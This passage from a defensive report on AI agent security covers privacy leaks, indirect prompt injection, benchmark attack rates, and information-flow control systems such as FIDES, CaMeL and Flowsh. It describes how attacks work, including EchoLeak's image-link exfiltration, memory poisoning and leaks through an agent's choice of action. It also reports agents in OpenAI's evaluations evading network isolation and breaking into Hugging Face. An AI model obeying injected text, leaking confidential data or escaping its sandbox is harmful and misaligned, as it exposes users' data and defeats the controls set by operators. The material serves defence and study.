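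The researchers trained only models with up to 8 billion parameters, and it is unclear how much the method would improve a larger model that already leaks less. People also disagree about what counts as a leak (two annotators gave the same answer 78.4% of the time), so even a perfectly trained agent would sometimes disappoint its user. A company is probably safer writing down its own norms for common cases, such as what a hiring manager may learn about an applicant, than depending on a model's general judgment.

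### Giving the agent less data

The access checks described earlier limit an agent to what its user may read, but they would not have protected Julian, because Maya is allowed to see his record. The software would also have to account for the task and the recipient. Tamber and colleagues mention an earlier system, AirGapAgent, that filters a user's data before passing it to the assistant. Fu and colleagues found that large volumes of company data made privacy failures worse, which indirectly supports such filtering.

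In AgentCIScope, the agent could complete each task with permitted facts alone, so a perfect filter would have prevented every leak without interfering with the tasks. But Guo and colleagues deliberately placed the forbidden facts in documents that the agent needed to open. For example, hiding the whole candidate file from Maya's assistant would also hide Julian's interview stage, which Ethan is entitled to know. The filter therefore has to remove individual passages, and if a language model chooses them, it may misjudge the norms just as the agent did.

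Fixed rules are more reliable for routine work. A company could store screening results separately from interview notes and give the assistant only the notes for writing an update. This takes some planning and does not help with requests that nobody foresaw.

### Human approval

An agent that is allowed to read confidential files may not need the ability to publish or send anything. The operator can require a person to approve anything the agent tries to publish or send. This works only if the agent has to wait for the person's decision and the person can see what it is about to release.

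In 69 of the 87 Cyberhaven runs with a leak, the confidential material became public without the agent having raised it with the user. In 54, the agent published before the user had replied. The experiment shows the danger of letting the agent decide when to ask and what to mention. It does not show how many leaks an attentive person would have stopped, because the simulated user told agents that asked for permission to use their own judgement.

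The software around the model can enforce both conditions. It can keep the publishing tool locked until someone approves, and display the exact text, attachments and recipients instead of the agent's summary. Maya has no reason to object if her assistant asks only "Send the candidate update to Ethan?", but if she sees the full draft, she can delete the sentence about Julian's criminal record. Glow similarly recommends configuring coding agents so that they cannot work unattended, and having the security team control that setting instead of individual developers.

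Reviewers will still miss some leaks. In at least 41 of the 57 leaks by open-weight models in Cyberhaven's test, the agent included confidential details in newly written text rather than publishing a whole confidential file, so a reviewer would have had to recognise those details. The software could help by highlighting passages that draw on documents marked confidential.

People who have to approve every routine email will probably also stop reading them carefully. Asking for approval only when a message leaves the company would reduce the burden, but it would not have stopped the email to Ethan. A better compromise may be to require approval whenever the agent has read a document from a sensitive category, such as personnel files, and is about to write to someone who does not have access to that document.

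## Hidden instructions that make an assistant send data out

Indirect prompt injection lets an outsider deliberately cause a leak by hiding instructions in an email, document or web page that an assistant reads for its user. The attacker needs no account with the company and never interacts with the assistant directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 notes that the attacker does not need to choose a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises them.

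### Why a model obeys text it was only meant to read

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, compares this attack with the older SQL injection. It gives the example of recruitment software that prompts a model to score a CV and includes the CV in the prompt. If the applicant has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, the model may do so. The developer thinks of the scoring request as an instruction and the CV as data, but the model receives both as one stream of tokens and only predicts the next token.

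SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form. Developers can prevent it by sending the form's text to the database separately from their own command, so that the database never runs the text. A language model has no such separate channel. Developers put labels between the parts of a prompt, but *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that untrusted text can still imitate trusted text.

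Telling the model to ignore every instruction it retrieves would make many agents useless. An employee may want an agent to install a program by following its manual, or to process an invoice according to a policy document. Wang and colleagues call these context-dependent tasks. The agent has to follow some of the text it reads and disregard the rest, and an attacker can write text that seems like something the agent should follow.

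### Three conditions for theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- The agent can read private data.
- It also reads untrusted content, meaning text that an attacker could have written.
- It can communicate with the outside world.

Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft. Without access to private data, a deceived agent has nothing to leak. If it reads only trusted text, the attacker cannot give it instructions, and if it cannot communicate outward, the data stays inside. However, an agent that meets only the first two conditions can still give its user a false summary or, if its tools allow it, delete files.

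The third condition covers more than email, since an agent can also send data out by requesting a web address, loading an image or showing a link that the user clicks. By June 2025, researchers had demonstrated such thefts on more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. According to Willison, the vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by blocking the channel that let data out. Attackers could still deceive the models after these fixes.

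Users can recreate the problem by connecting tools from different suppliers, which no single supplier can prevent. A single tool can also meet all three conditions. A GitHub connector did so because it could read public reports that anyone could file, open private code and publish proposed changes. An ordinary email account also meets them if the agent can both read and send messages.

### EchoLeak

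In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that met all three conditions. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how an attack would work:

1. An outsider's email arrives in an employee's inbox with instructions for Copilot in its text.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work, and Copilot retrieves the email together with private files.
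3. Following the instructions, Copilot writes an answer containing an image link with confidential details in its address.
4. The employee's program fetches the image automatically, which sends the details to the attacker.

The employee did not have to click anything. Microsoft's detector for injected instructions, its filter for links in answers and its restriction on image sources all failed. Access rights did not help either, because Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to read.

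Aim Labs reported the flaw privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not need to do anything. It published an advisory on 11 June and found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

Reddy and Gujral argue that keeping outside emails strictly separate from internal documents in the prompt could have blocked the attack. Excluding outside emails entirely would remove Willison's second condition, but Copilot would miss relevant information, such as a customer's reply about the project.

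### Defences in and around the model

Developers train models to rank the operator's and user's instructions above anything in retrieved text. For example, the training might reward a model for summarising an email that says "forward this" without forwarding it. David C describes this as laying a distinction between instructions and data over a technology that does not have one. This training can make a model less likely to obey an attacker, but it cannot guarantee that the model will rank instructions correctly when they are worded in new ways.

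Operators can also put security rules in the system prompt, but these may offer little protection. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) tested such rules against an attack in which an agent saves an instruction from a planted document to its memory and follows it in a later session. Willison's conditions therefore do not all have to be met in the same conversation. One rule prohibited the agent from emailing any address that the user had not supplied in the current session. Seven open-weight models with reproducible results leaked the document in every run despite the rules. Leong had chosen models that were vulnerable to the attack, so other models may follow such rules better.

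**Marking untrusted text.** The software can put tags around an outside email and tell the model to treat everything between them only as information. David C cites research by Microsoft in which marking made it harder for injections to succeed. But the tags are only text in the prompt, so the model can still follow an instruction between them.

A detector has to check the text that contains the hidden instructions. In Leong's experiment, two filters checked only the user's message, so the planted document never reached them. A small classifier that checked retrieved documents processed the planted one in all 360 runs but never removed it, and a small language model did no better. Three leading models recognised the document as malicious when asked to judge it, so a more capable detector can help, although it would cost more to run.

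Anthropic uses detectors to inspect what tools return before the model acts on it. In a setting called auto mode, a second classifier checks the model's proposed actions and blocks dangerous ones, so an attacker has to get past both. Detectors have the same general limits as other classifiers. Willison regards a product that catches 95% of attacks as a failure by the standards of web security, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

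Asking the user to approve an email before it goes out can stop a theft if the user notices that the recipient is wrong. But EchoLeak involved no email to approve, because the data left when the program displayed the answer. An attacker can also make the recipient look legitimate. In 39 of 40 runs of Leong's test, GPT-5.4's replies presented the attacker's address as part of an applicable company rule, which a busy employee might well accept. The approval screen would be more useful if it also showed that the address came from a retrieved document and not from the user or the company directory.

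Removing one of the agent's tools sometimes works better than these measures, but the agent may still leak data another way. When Leong took away the tool that recalled stored memories, eight of nine models stopped leaking. In a separate test, three other models still leaked in 13, 22 and 39 of 40 runs, because they could retrieve the planted document again.

### How often attacks succeed

The security company Gray Swan and several partners, including the UK AI Security Institute, built a benchmark of 37 scenarios. Its 1,804 attacks come from public competitions and worked well across different models. Anthropic reported the figures in the table, which show the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts.

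| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

After 15 attempts, the best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their injection detectors, so the comparison does not seem to favour Claude in that respect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. However, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from users less often than the other models in the comparison.

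Repeating an attack that has only a 1% success rate raises the chance that it works at least once, as it does with attempts to extract memorised text. If the attempts are independent, that chance is 9.6% after 10 attempts, 63.4% after 100 and 86.6% after 200. An attacker who sends one email to 1,000 assistants, each with a 1% chance of obeying it, can expect about ten to do so.

The technology news site VentureBeat reports how often hidden instructions succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, when the model operated a computer through the screen. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 200 attempts raised the rate to 78.6%. The rate would have passed 85% after ten attempts if they had been independent, but some scenarios were probably much harder to attack than others. Safeguards lowered the rate after 200 attempts to 57.1%. In a restricted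 coding setting, the same model resisted every attempt, so an operator needs results for the kind of work its own agent does.

Gray Swan also has an automated attacker that learns from its failures. The table shows its results on 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each and the models' reasoning switched on.

| Model | Successful attempts, no detector | Successful attempts, with detector | Scenarios with at least one success, with detector |
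|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.9% | 34.1% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |

The detector stopped about four-fifths of the attempts against Opus 5 that would otherwise have succeeded, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario. Anthropic considers this a stress test because the attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios. Real attackers usually do not know the details of their target, and they are more likely to be noticed if they try repeatedly.

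Results were much better when agents used a web browser. In 1,100 attempts across 110 scenarios, 29 attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded without safeguards and none did with auto mode. One attack on Fable 5 got through auto mode in these 2026 tests. Anthropic said it had checked all the successful browser attacks by hand, that they involved only low-severity scenarios, and that it was working to prevent them. The test was controlled, so no customer lost data.

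### How tests mislead

Leong first tested 21 models from leading developers ten times each and found no leaks. The agents were supposed to look up company rules, but the document store was empty, so they never encountered a hostile instruction. After Leong added documents containing such instructions, three Gemini models that had seemed safe leaked in 1, 5 and 10 of 10 runs.

An error in the test software can have the same effect. In an earlier version of Leong's experiment, the memory tool discarded the attacker's instruction. GPT-5.1 leaked in all ten runs after Leong fixed the error, and in none when he restored it. He therefore repeated the whole test in October 2026 with 29 models. Eighteen leaked at least once, and seven of these leaked in at least nine of ten runs.

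A model can also appear safe because it did not do the task. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 leaked nothing in 40 runs each, but the user had asked only for a draft and the models sent almost no emails. When the user supplied the content and asked for the email to be sent, GPT-5.4 leaked data in all 20 runs, GPT-5.6-sol in 5 of 20 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 6 of 20. A useful test should therefore check that the agent read the hostile text and had a reason to use the channel that could leak data.

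Ten runs are also too few to show that a model is safe. With no leaks in ten runs, the true rate could still be as high as 28%. GPT-5.5 did not leak in its first ten runs but leaked in 8 of the next 30.

Tests can also exaggerate the danger. Leong's document store held only three documents, two of them hostile, and most searches returned all three. In a real company, the agent might never retrieve a planted document. The tools were also simulated, so the results are better for comparing defences than for predicting how often companies will lose data.

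The success of an attack can depend more on the strength of the attacker than on the model. In the 40 coding scenarios without a detector, Gray Swan's original automated attacker succeeded in 2.7% of attempts on Opus 5, and its improved version succeeded in 90.9%. This agrees with the earlier finding that defences often fail against attackers who adapt. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of 37 papers on attacks used automated search to improve the attacks, while tests of defences relied mainly on fixed templates.

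When a separate filter suspects misuse for hacking, Fable 5.1 passes the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. This happened to about 64% of requests in the test with the improved attacker. All the successful attacks were among those requests, and none were among the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter meant to prevent hacking therefore made these attacks more likely to succeed. Future attacks may still succeed against Fable 5.1, however, because Gray Swan trains its attacker against earlier Claude models.

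Many benchmarks also make restrictive defences look better than they are. If an agent can complete every task without following any retrieved text, a defence that ignores all such text will seem both safe and useful. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on AgentPI, a benchmark they built that includes context-dependent tasks. None combined high trustworthiness, usefulness and low delay. Some that restricted the agent's actions needed up to three times as much computation, or refused complex tasks early on.

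### Whether the problem can be solved

David C, a technical director at the NCSC, thinks that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection in the way they can prevent SQL injection. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone without its privileges can trick into using them. Developers can fix ordinary programs of this kind, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He advises companies to be wary of products that claim to stop prompt injection and to ask instead how they reduce the risk.

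Anthropic calls preventing prompt injection one of its highest priorities and reports steady improvement, but it does not claim to have solved the problem. In 2025, Microsoft still considered deterministic detection an open research problem. In tests, the newest models resisted most known attacks, but a persistent attacker still succeeded in nearly every coding scenario.

A company should therefore assume that the model will follow some hidden instructions, and limit the damage with controls that work even when it does. Attackers usually need several tries to get an injection right, so David C recommends logging tool calls and investigating those that fail, which may reveal an attack before it succeeds. If a company cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice for the task.

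## Controlling where data may flow

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and lets the data move only where its labels permit. Ordinary software checks the labels, so an attacker who deceives the model still has to get past a fixed rule. Its mathematics dates from a 1976 paper by the computer scientist Dorothy Denning.

### Labels and how they combine

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each item of data two labels. The confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the item. The integrity label is U (untrusted) if an attacker could have written the item and T (trusted) otherwise. Sensitivity labels in office software can help administrators set the confidentiality label, but "Confidential" alone doesn't identify the permitted readers.

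The labels form a lattice, which means that they have an order and that any two of them can be combined. The order x ⊑ y means that data labelled x may flow to a place labelled y. For integrity, T ⊑ U, because trusted text can go anywhere that accepts untrusted text, but not the other way round. For readers, R₁ ⊑ R₂ when R₂ ⊆ R₁, so data can move to a place with fewer readers but never to one with more. When an agent combines two items, the software joins their labels:

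(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (i₁ ⊔ i₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

The combined label has integrity U unless both items are T, and its readers are those who may read both items. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one report and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of the two. The software cannot tell which parts of the context a model used, so it normally gives the output the combined label of the whole context.

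Before a tool call runs, a checker applies one or both of these rules:

- **Recipient rule.** If P is the set of recipients and R is the set of permitted readers of the data, the call may go ahead only if P ⊆ R. Every recipient must be a permitted reader.
- **Trusted-action rule.** The call may go ahead only if the agent decided on it in a trusted context and every argument that matters, such as a payee's account number, is also trusted.

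The recipient rule is the same test that Liu applies before a fact enters a conversation, moved to the point where data leaves.

### A board paper and a web page

Suppose a company's board consists of Ana, Ben and Chloe, and Ana asks her agent for help with a merger. The agent reads a confidential board paper and a rival's public web page. It then tries to email Oscar, an outsider, and afterwards Ben.

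| Step | Integrity of the context | Permitted readers | Recipient rule | Trusted-action rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana makes her request | T | Everyone | – | – |
| The agent reads the board paper | T | Ana, Ben, Chloe | – | – |
| The agent reads the web page | U | Ana, Ben, Chloe | – | – |
| It tries to email Oscar | U | Ana, Ben, Chloe | Fails | Fails |
| It tries to email Ben | U | Ana, Ben, Chloe | Passes | Fails |

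Reading the public web page does not widen the set of permitted readers, because the context still contains the board paper. The email to Oscar fails both rules even if the model obeys an instruction on the page.

Whether the email to Ben is sent depends on the policy. If the company requires both rules, the checker blocks it, although Ben is allowed to read everything in it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lets a tool send data if either rule is satisfied, so Ben would receive the email. This policy would also have let the agent write to Oscar before it opened the web page, because it assumes that a decision made in a trusted context reflects what Ana wants. It stops an attacker from stealing the board paper, but it doesn't stop the agent from misjudging on its own who should see it. A company worried about both should always apply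 the recipient rule and accept that staff will have to approve more messages.

### FIDES and the two-model design

One web page was enough to make Ana's whole conversation untrusted. FIDES, an agent that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, avoids this by using two models, a design that Willison proposed in 2023. The planner decides which tools to call but normally sees no untrusted text. An isolated model reads that text but has no tools. Suppose a user asks for a summary of three emails to go to a colleague on Slack:

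1. The planner calls the email tool. The software stores the untrusted text in a variable, a named container, and shows the planner only the name.
2. The planner asks the isolated model to summarise whatever the variable holds. The software stores the summary in another variable, which is also untrusted.
3. The planner asks the Slack tool to send the second variable to the colleague.
4. The checker compares the labels with the policy. The planner chose the action and the recipient in a trusted context, so the message may go out even though its text is untrusted.

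A hidden instruction in one of the emails reaches only the isolated model, which cannot send anything.

Sometimes the next step depends on what the text contains, as when the user wants a calendar entry only if an email proposes a meeting. The isolated model can then give a yes-or-no answer, through which an attacker can hardly pass instructions. The planner can also read the full contents of a variable, but its context then becomes untrusted and the checker restricts what the planner may do next.

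Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in a simulated office, travel service, bank and Slack workspace. It also has 36 goals that an attacker tries to achieve through planted text. Without policy checks, attacks succeeded 152 times against a basic GPT-4o agent and 21 times against FIDES. With the checks, no attacks succeeded against either. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking.

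| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The checks alone provided the security, and the two-model design completed some of the tasks that the basic agent could not complete under the checks. Travel was the exception, because most of its tools may run in an untrusted context as long as no confidential data leaks. The checks therefore did not reduce the number of travel tasks the basic agent completed, while GPT-4o had trouble working with variables. The reasoning model o1 raised FIDES's travel score to 68%. Many of the remaining failures were intended. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

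### CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) also separates a planner from an isolated model. Its planner turns the user's request into a complete program before any tool returns results. Each value in the program carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it (Girrens and Wang, 2026, *SPA*). The software running the program checks this record against each tool's own policy. CaMeL cannot change its plan after reading a document, whereas FIDES can open a variable and revise its plan.

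In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs without policy checks and 18 of 48 with them. Their attacks on CaMeL using GPT-5.2 and a second model succeeded in 5 of 622 completed runs without the checks and in none of 588 with them.

Most of CaMeL's protection in this test therefore came from fixing the plan in advance. In about two-thirds of the task and attack combinations, the attacker needed a tool that the plan would never have included. The checks stopped the few remaining attacks but also cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half. A bank might still accept that reduction for payments, where one successful attack could be very expensive.

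### Plans that span several requests

Agents that remember earlier work give an attacker more time. Girrens and Wang describe a user who asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice and on Tuesday to pay it. If an attacker changed the account number on the invoice, the payment goes to the attacker, even if the invoice contains no hidden instruction.

Their system, SPA, calls the planner once for each request and checks the entire plan before running any of it. It saves results with their labels. On Tuesday the planner can see that an invoice exists, but not what it contains. The software fetches the details only when the plan runs, with Monday's label still attached, so the checker can refuse to use an untrusted account number for a payment.

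On AgentDojo, the label checks reduced successful attacks from 0.4% (four of 949 runs) to zero, but also reduced completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%. On a version that spreads each task over several requests, successful attacks fell from 0.3% to 0.2% and completed tasks from 62.5% to 35.3%. These attacks rarely relied on something the agent had saved earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how well SPA handles the Monday-to-Tuesday problem. Girrens and Wang used a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, and a stronger one might complete more tasks.

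### Labels for the command line

Coding agents do much of their work through a shell, the program that runs typed commands. A single command can start other programs that read files and contact websites, so a checker cannot reliably predict its effects. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors each command as it runs. The system records the files and websites that the command reads and combines their labels. File changes stay in a temporary layer until the checker approves them. Network requests pass through a proxy, a program between the agent and the internet, which holds back any request that breaks the policy. The system also stores labels with the files, so the labels still apply in the next session.

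Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with sandboxes, which restrict an agent to fixed files and websites. They used GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks, such as planning a week from emails and a calendar. In one setting, an ideal approver rejected every harmful action and accepted the rest. In the other, nobody was available to approve actions, and the researchers assumed an attacker completely controlled the model once it read planted text.

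| Set-up | Tasks completed with an approver | Approvals per completed task | Tasks completed with no approver | Successful attacks with no approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 47.1% | 0 of 39 |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0 of 40 |

Flowsh completed almost as many tasks as the permissive sandbox with less than a fifth of the approvals. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, approvals per completed task fell from 9.7 to 0.4, and the completion rate fell from 77.5% to 67.8%. Tasks took 17% to 34% longer.

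Without an approver, Flowsh completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data and 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data. An unattended agent with this protection is therefore much better suited to a company's own files than to incoming email.

### Flow control for privacy

FIDES, CaMeL and SPA mainly address hidden instructions. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) addresses people who persuade an assistant to disclose data, for example by presenting the disclosure as ordinary teamwork. Its system, FlowSeal, keeps a register of sensitive records, their owners and the people allowed to receive them. Each time the assistant tries to write or share something, separate software checks the destination. It allows trusted recipients, refuses blocked ones and has the content checked if the recipient is neither.

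That content check uses a language model, which receives only the protected records and the proposed message and labels the message "safe" or "blocked". An attacker cannot converse with the model or prevent the software from calling it, but the model can still make mistakes. The proof that FlowSeal protects confidential records holds only if the model never labels an unsafe message "safe".

In the researchers' tests, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of sensitive items, depending on the attack. For one attack, it reduced leakage from 52.2% to 0.5%. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. FlowSeal reduces task completion much less than SPA does, probably because it does not stop untrusted text from influencing actions. Shim and colleagues leave the handling of hidden instructions to other defences.

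FlowSeal also comes closer than the other systems to contextual integrity, because permission depends on whose information it is and who would receive it. It might have stopped Maya's assistant from telling Ethan about Julian's criminal record if someone had registered the record as sensitive without listing Ethan as a permitted recipient.

### Labels that spread

As an agent keeps combining the labels of the data it reads, its context may end up both untrusted and off-limits to any other reader. The agent then cannot send anything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion and describes accurate tracking of labels through a language model as an open problem.

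One response is to estimate which inputs affected an output and drop the labels of the rest. *Sightline* (2026) tests this on AgentDojo. Its method removed more of the unnecessary labels than seven alternatives, the best of which removed 38.3%, and no attack got past the trusted-action rule. However, it kept the labels of only "almost all" the attack inputs. Because the estimate can occasionally drop a necessary label, this approach makes protection likely but doesn't guarantee it.

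*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) keeps the cautious labels and gives the agent ways to continue when the checker blocks it. The agent can open a temporary branch of the conversation, read the untrusted text there and return only an answer from a fixed list. Ana's agent could use a branch to get a "yes" or "no" on whether the rival's page announces a merger. If the company has decided to trust answers of this form, the main conversation stays trusted and the email to Ben passes both rules. In 1,320 protected test runs, no attack succeeded, and APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks. These results depend on the policies the researchers wrote for the tests.

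### Who writes the policies

The checker can apply a rule perfectly and still leak data if someone has mislabelled it. In the FIDES tests, Costa and colleagues marked a type of field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. This keeps labelling errors out of the test of the mechanism, but a company cannot know in advance where an attacker will place text. Missing a field could let an attack through, while marking everything as untrusted would block much ordinary work.

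Existing records can supply many of the labels. An email's permitted readers can be its sender and recipients, and a document's can come from its access list. This saves work but repeats any mistakes in those permissions. APPA can leave a tool's output unlabelled until a rule needs the label, and it blocks the action if no trusted procedure can supply the label. A company can therefore start with its most sensitive tools.

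Rules for actions are harder to write because users give agents new tasks in ordinary language. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that a phrase such as "do not share sensitive data" has no fixed meaning that software could enforce. A language model can translate it into a formal rule, but nobody has found a reliable way to check the translation. For now, people who understand the work should write the rules for actions such as payments and external email.

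### Exceptions and human approval

Some legitimate tasks break the rules. A lawyer may need to send a confidential contract to the other side, and an accountant may have to pay a supplier using details from an email. Someone then has to declassify the data (allow more people to read it) or endorse it (treat untrusted data as trusted). If the model could do this by itself after reading untrusted text, an attacker could put a request for an exception in that text.

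Kolluri and colleagues developed Prudentia, a version of FIDES that gives the planner the rules and lets it ask the user to endorse data. If a harmless email lists ten jobs for the agent, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves time, but a careless endorsement also covers any instructions hidden in the email. Prudentia does not offer general declassification, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on its recipient and purpose. APPA is stricter and ties each approval to one exact tool call.

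Kolluri and colleagues also argue that the usual comparisons exaggerate the drawbacks of flow control. Those comparisons are between a protected agent that never asks for help and an unprotected one that may do anything. In practice, many ordinary agents must get human approval before every important action. With no human approvals, an ordinary agent using o3-mini could complete 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks, FIDES 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%. The argument is a good one for companies that already require approvals, but weaker for those that let their agents work unattended.

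Fewer permission requests may also lead to better decisions. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. However, the researchers have not tested whether people make better choices when Flowsh asks less often and explains where the data would go.

### Leaks through the choice of action

Suppose an agent emails the word "hello" to an outsider only if an account holds more than $500,000. The message contains no confidential data, but its arrival reveals that the balance is above that amount. An attacker who can repeat the test with different amounts needs only 20 yes-or-no answers to pick out one value from about a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576).

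FIDES does not guarantee protection against this. Costa and colleagues chose a weaker property called explicit secrecy, which covers the data an agent passes along but not what an observer can infer from its choice of actions. They argue that full protection would prevent an agent from doing almost anything visible to outsiders after reading a secret. CaMeL does block the simple version of the "hello" email. Garby and colleagues found more complicated programs that leaked data despite its labels, because CaMeL updated the labels only for the steps that ran, and an observer can sometimes learn as much from a step that the program skipped.

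Garby and colleagues address this with the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents. When a program makes a decision based on secret data, the actions that follow from that decision are also labeled secret. They give a computer-checked proof that programs in this language satisfy noninterference, which means that changing a secret does not change what an outsider can observe, except possibly whether the program finishes. The proof also covers programs that a language model writes while it works, but people still have to label the data sources correctly and put the right checks on the tools.

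Randori, an agent written in this language, first tests its plan on simulated data, so that it can correct errors without being influenced by real documents. With GPT-5.2, it completed 36 of 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its checks on, so stronger proofs do not have to make an agent useless. Part of this advantage comes from more permissive rules, since Randori applies only some of CaMeL's policies and its plans may endorse untrusted data. Without endorsement, its score with another model fell from 36 to 30.

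### False content in a permitted flow

Two of the 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. The agent followed the user's plan but used false data. Blocking endorsement would have prevented the payment, but it would also have prevented the agent from paying a genuine bill in this way.

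The two-model design has a similar weakness. An email can cause the isolated model to write an empty or misleading summary, and the planner will pass the summary on without reading it. APPA's temporary branch can return "yes" when the correct answer is "no", since both are on the list. Costa and colleagues counted no successful attacks on FIDES, but they excluded attacks that altered only the text of an answer and did not change the agent's actions or leak confidential data. Some answers may therefore still have been false.

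A stricter policy could require the text of a message to be trusted as well as the decision to send it, but then Ana's agent could never tell Ben what the rival's web page contains. Keeping the untrusted label visible might be more useful, because Ben would know where a figure came from. Even a trusted label only describes the source and doesn't guarantee that a figure is correct, since a colleague can send a wrong one from a properly authenticated account.

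### Simpler limits on outgoing traffic

A company can restrict outgoing data without labelling it. The simplest way is to list the websites and services an agent may contact and block the rest. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app that let hidden instructions make the app send a user's later conversations to an attacker's server through an invisible image, much as in EchoLeak. Allowing images only from a short list of sources would have blocked the attacker's server.

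The list of permitted sites has to be short to be effective, but agents need many sites for ordinary work. In the Flowsh tests, agents in the strict sandbox could reach only sites that supply software packages, and they completed 1.9% of the Terminal-Bench runs. A permitted site can also receive confidential data. A list that included GitHub would not have stopped coding agents from publishing the internal screenshots that Glow found there.

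The list has to apply to every connection, including indirect ones. In OpenAI's internal evaluations, engineers tried to isolate agents by restricting their direct connections, but a shared service for downloading software could still make outside requests for them. The agents used it to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. A company should test what each approved service can do on an agent's behalf.

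Narrow credentials limit the damage an agent can do once it reaches a service. An agent that prepares a monthly sales report could have a key that expires the same day and lets it read one folder but not share files. Even an attacker with full control of the agent could not use that key to open the personnel records. Kim and colleagues suggest that Flowsh could hold such keys and control when an agent may use them, though they have not built this.

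Finally, a company can send all of an agent's traffic through a proxy that decrypts it and keeps a log. David C's advice to investigate failed tool calls applies to blocked requests too. The time, destination, amount of data and any labels are usually enough to start an investigation, so the log does not need the full text of every message.

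## False statements the model makes up

Access rights and flow labels control where information goes but do not ensure that it is true. A model can state a falsehood even when nobody is attacking it and every permission is correct, so hallucination is an internal threat. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

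Those dates contradict facts about the outside world, but a hallucination can also contradict the text in the prompt. When the researchers asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, although there is only one. A company's assistant might make either kind of error, for example by inventing a court case or by misstating the notice period in a contract it summarises.

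### Why training produces errors

The first stage of training, called pretraining, fits the model to a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, prove that this stage leads to errors even if every sentence in the text is true. Their proof connects writing with the simpler task of labelling statements as valid or false. A model that rarely writes falsehoods must give valid statements higher probabilities than false ones, so its probabilities could also serve to label them. If the labelling is poor, the writing must be poor too:

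err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv is its error rate when it labels an even mix of valid and false statements. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false answers. δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in the training text, and pretraining pushes it towards zero.

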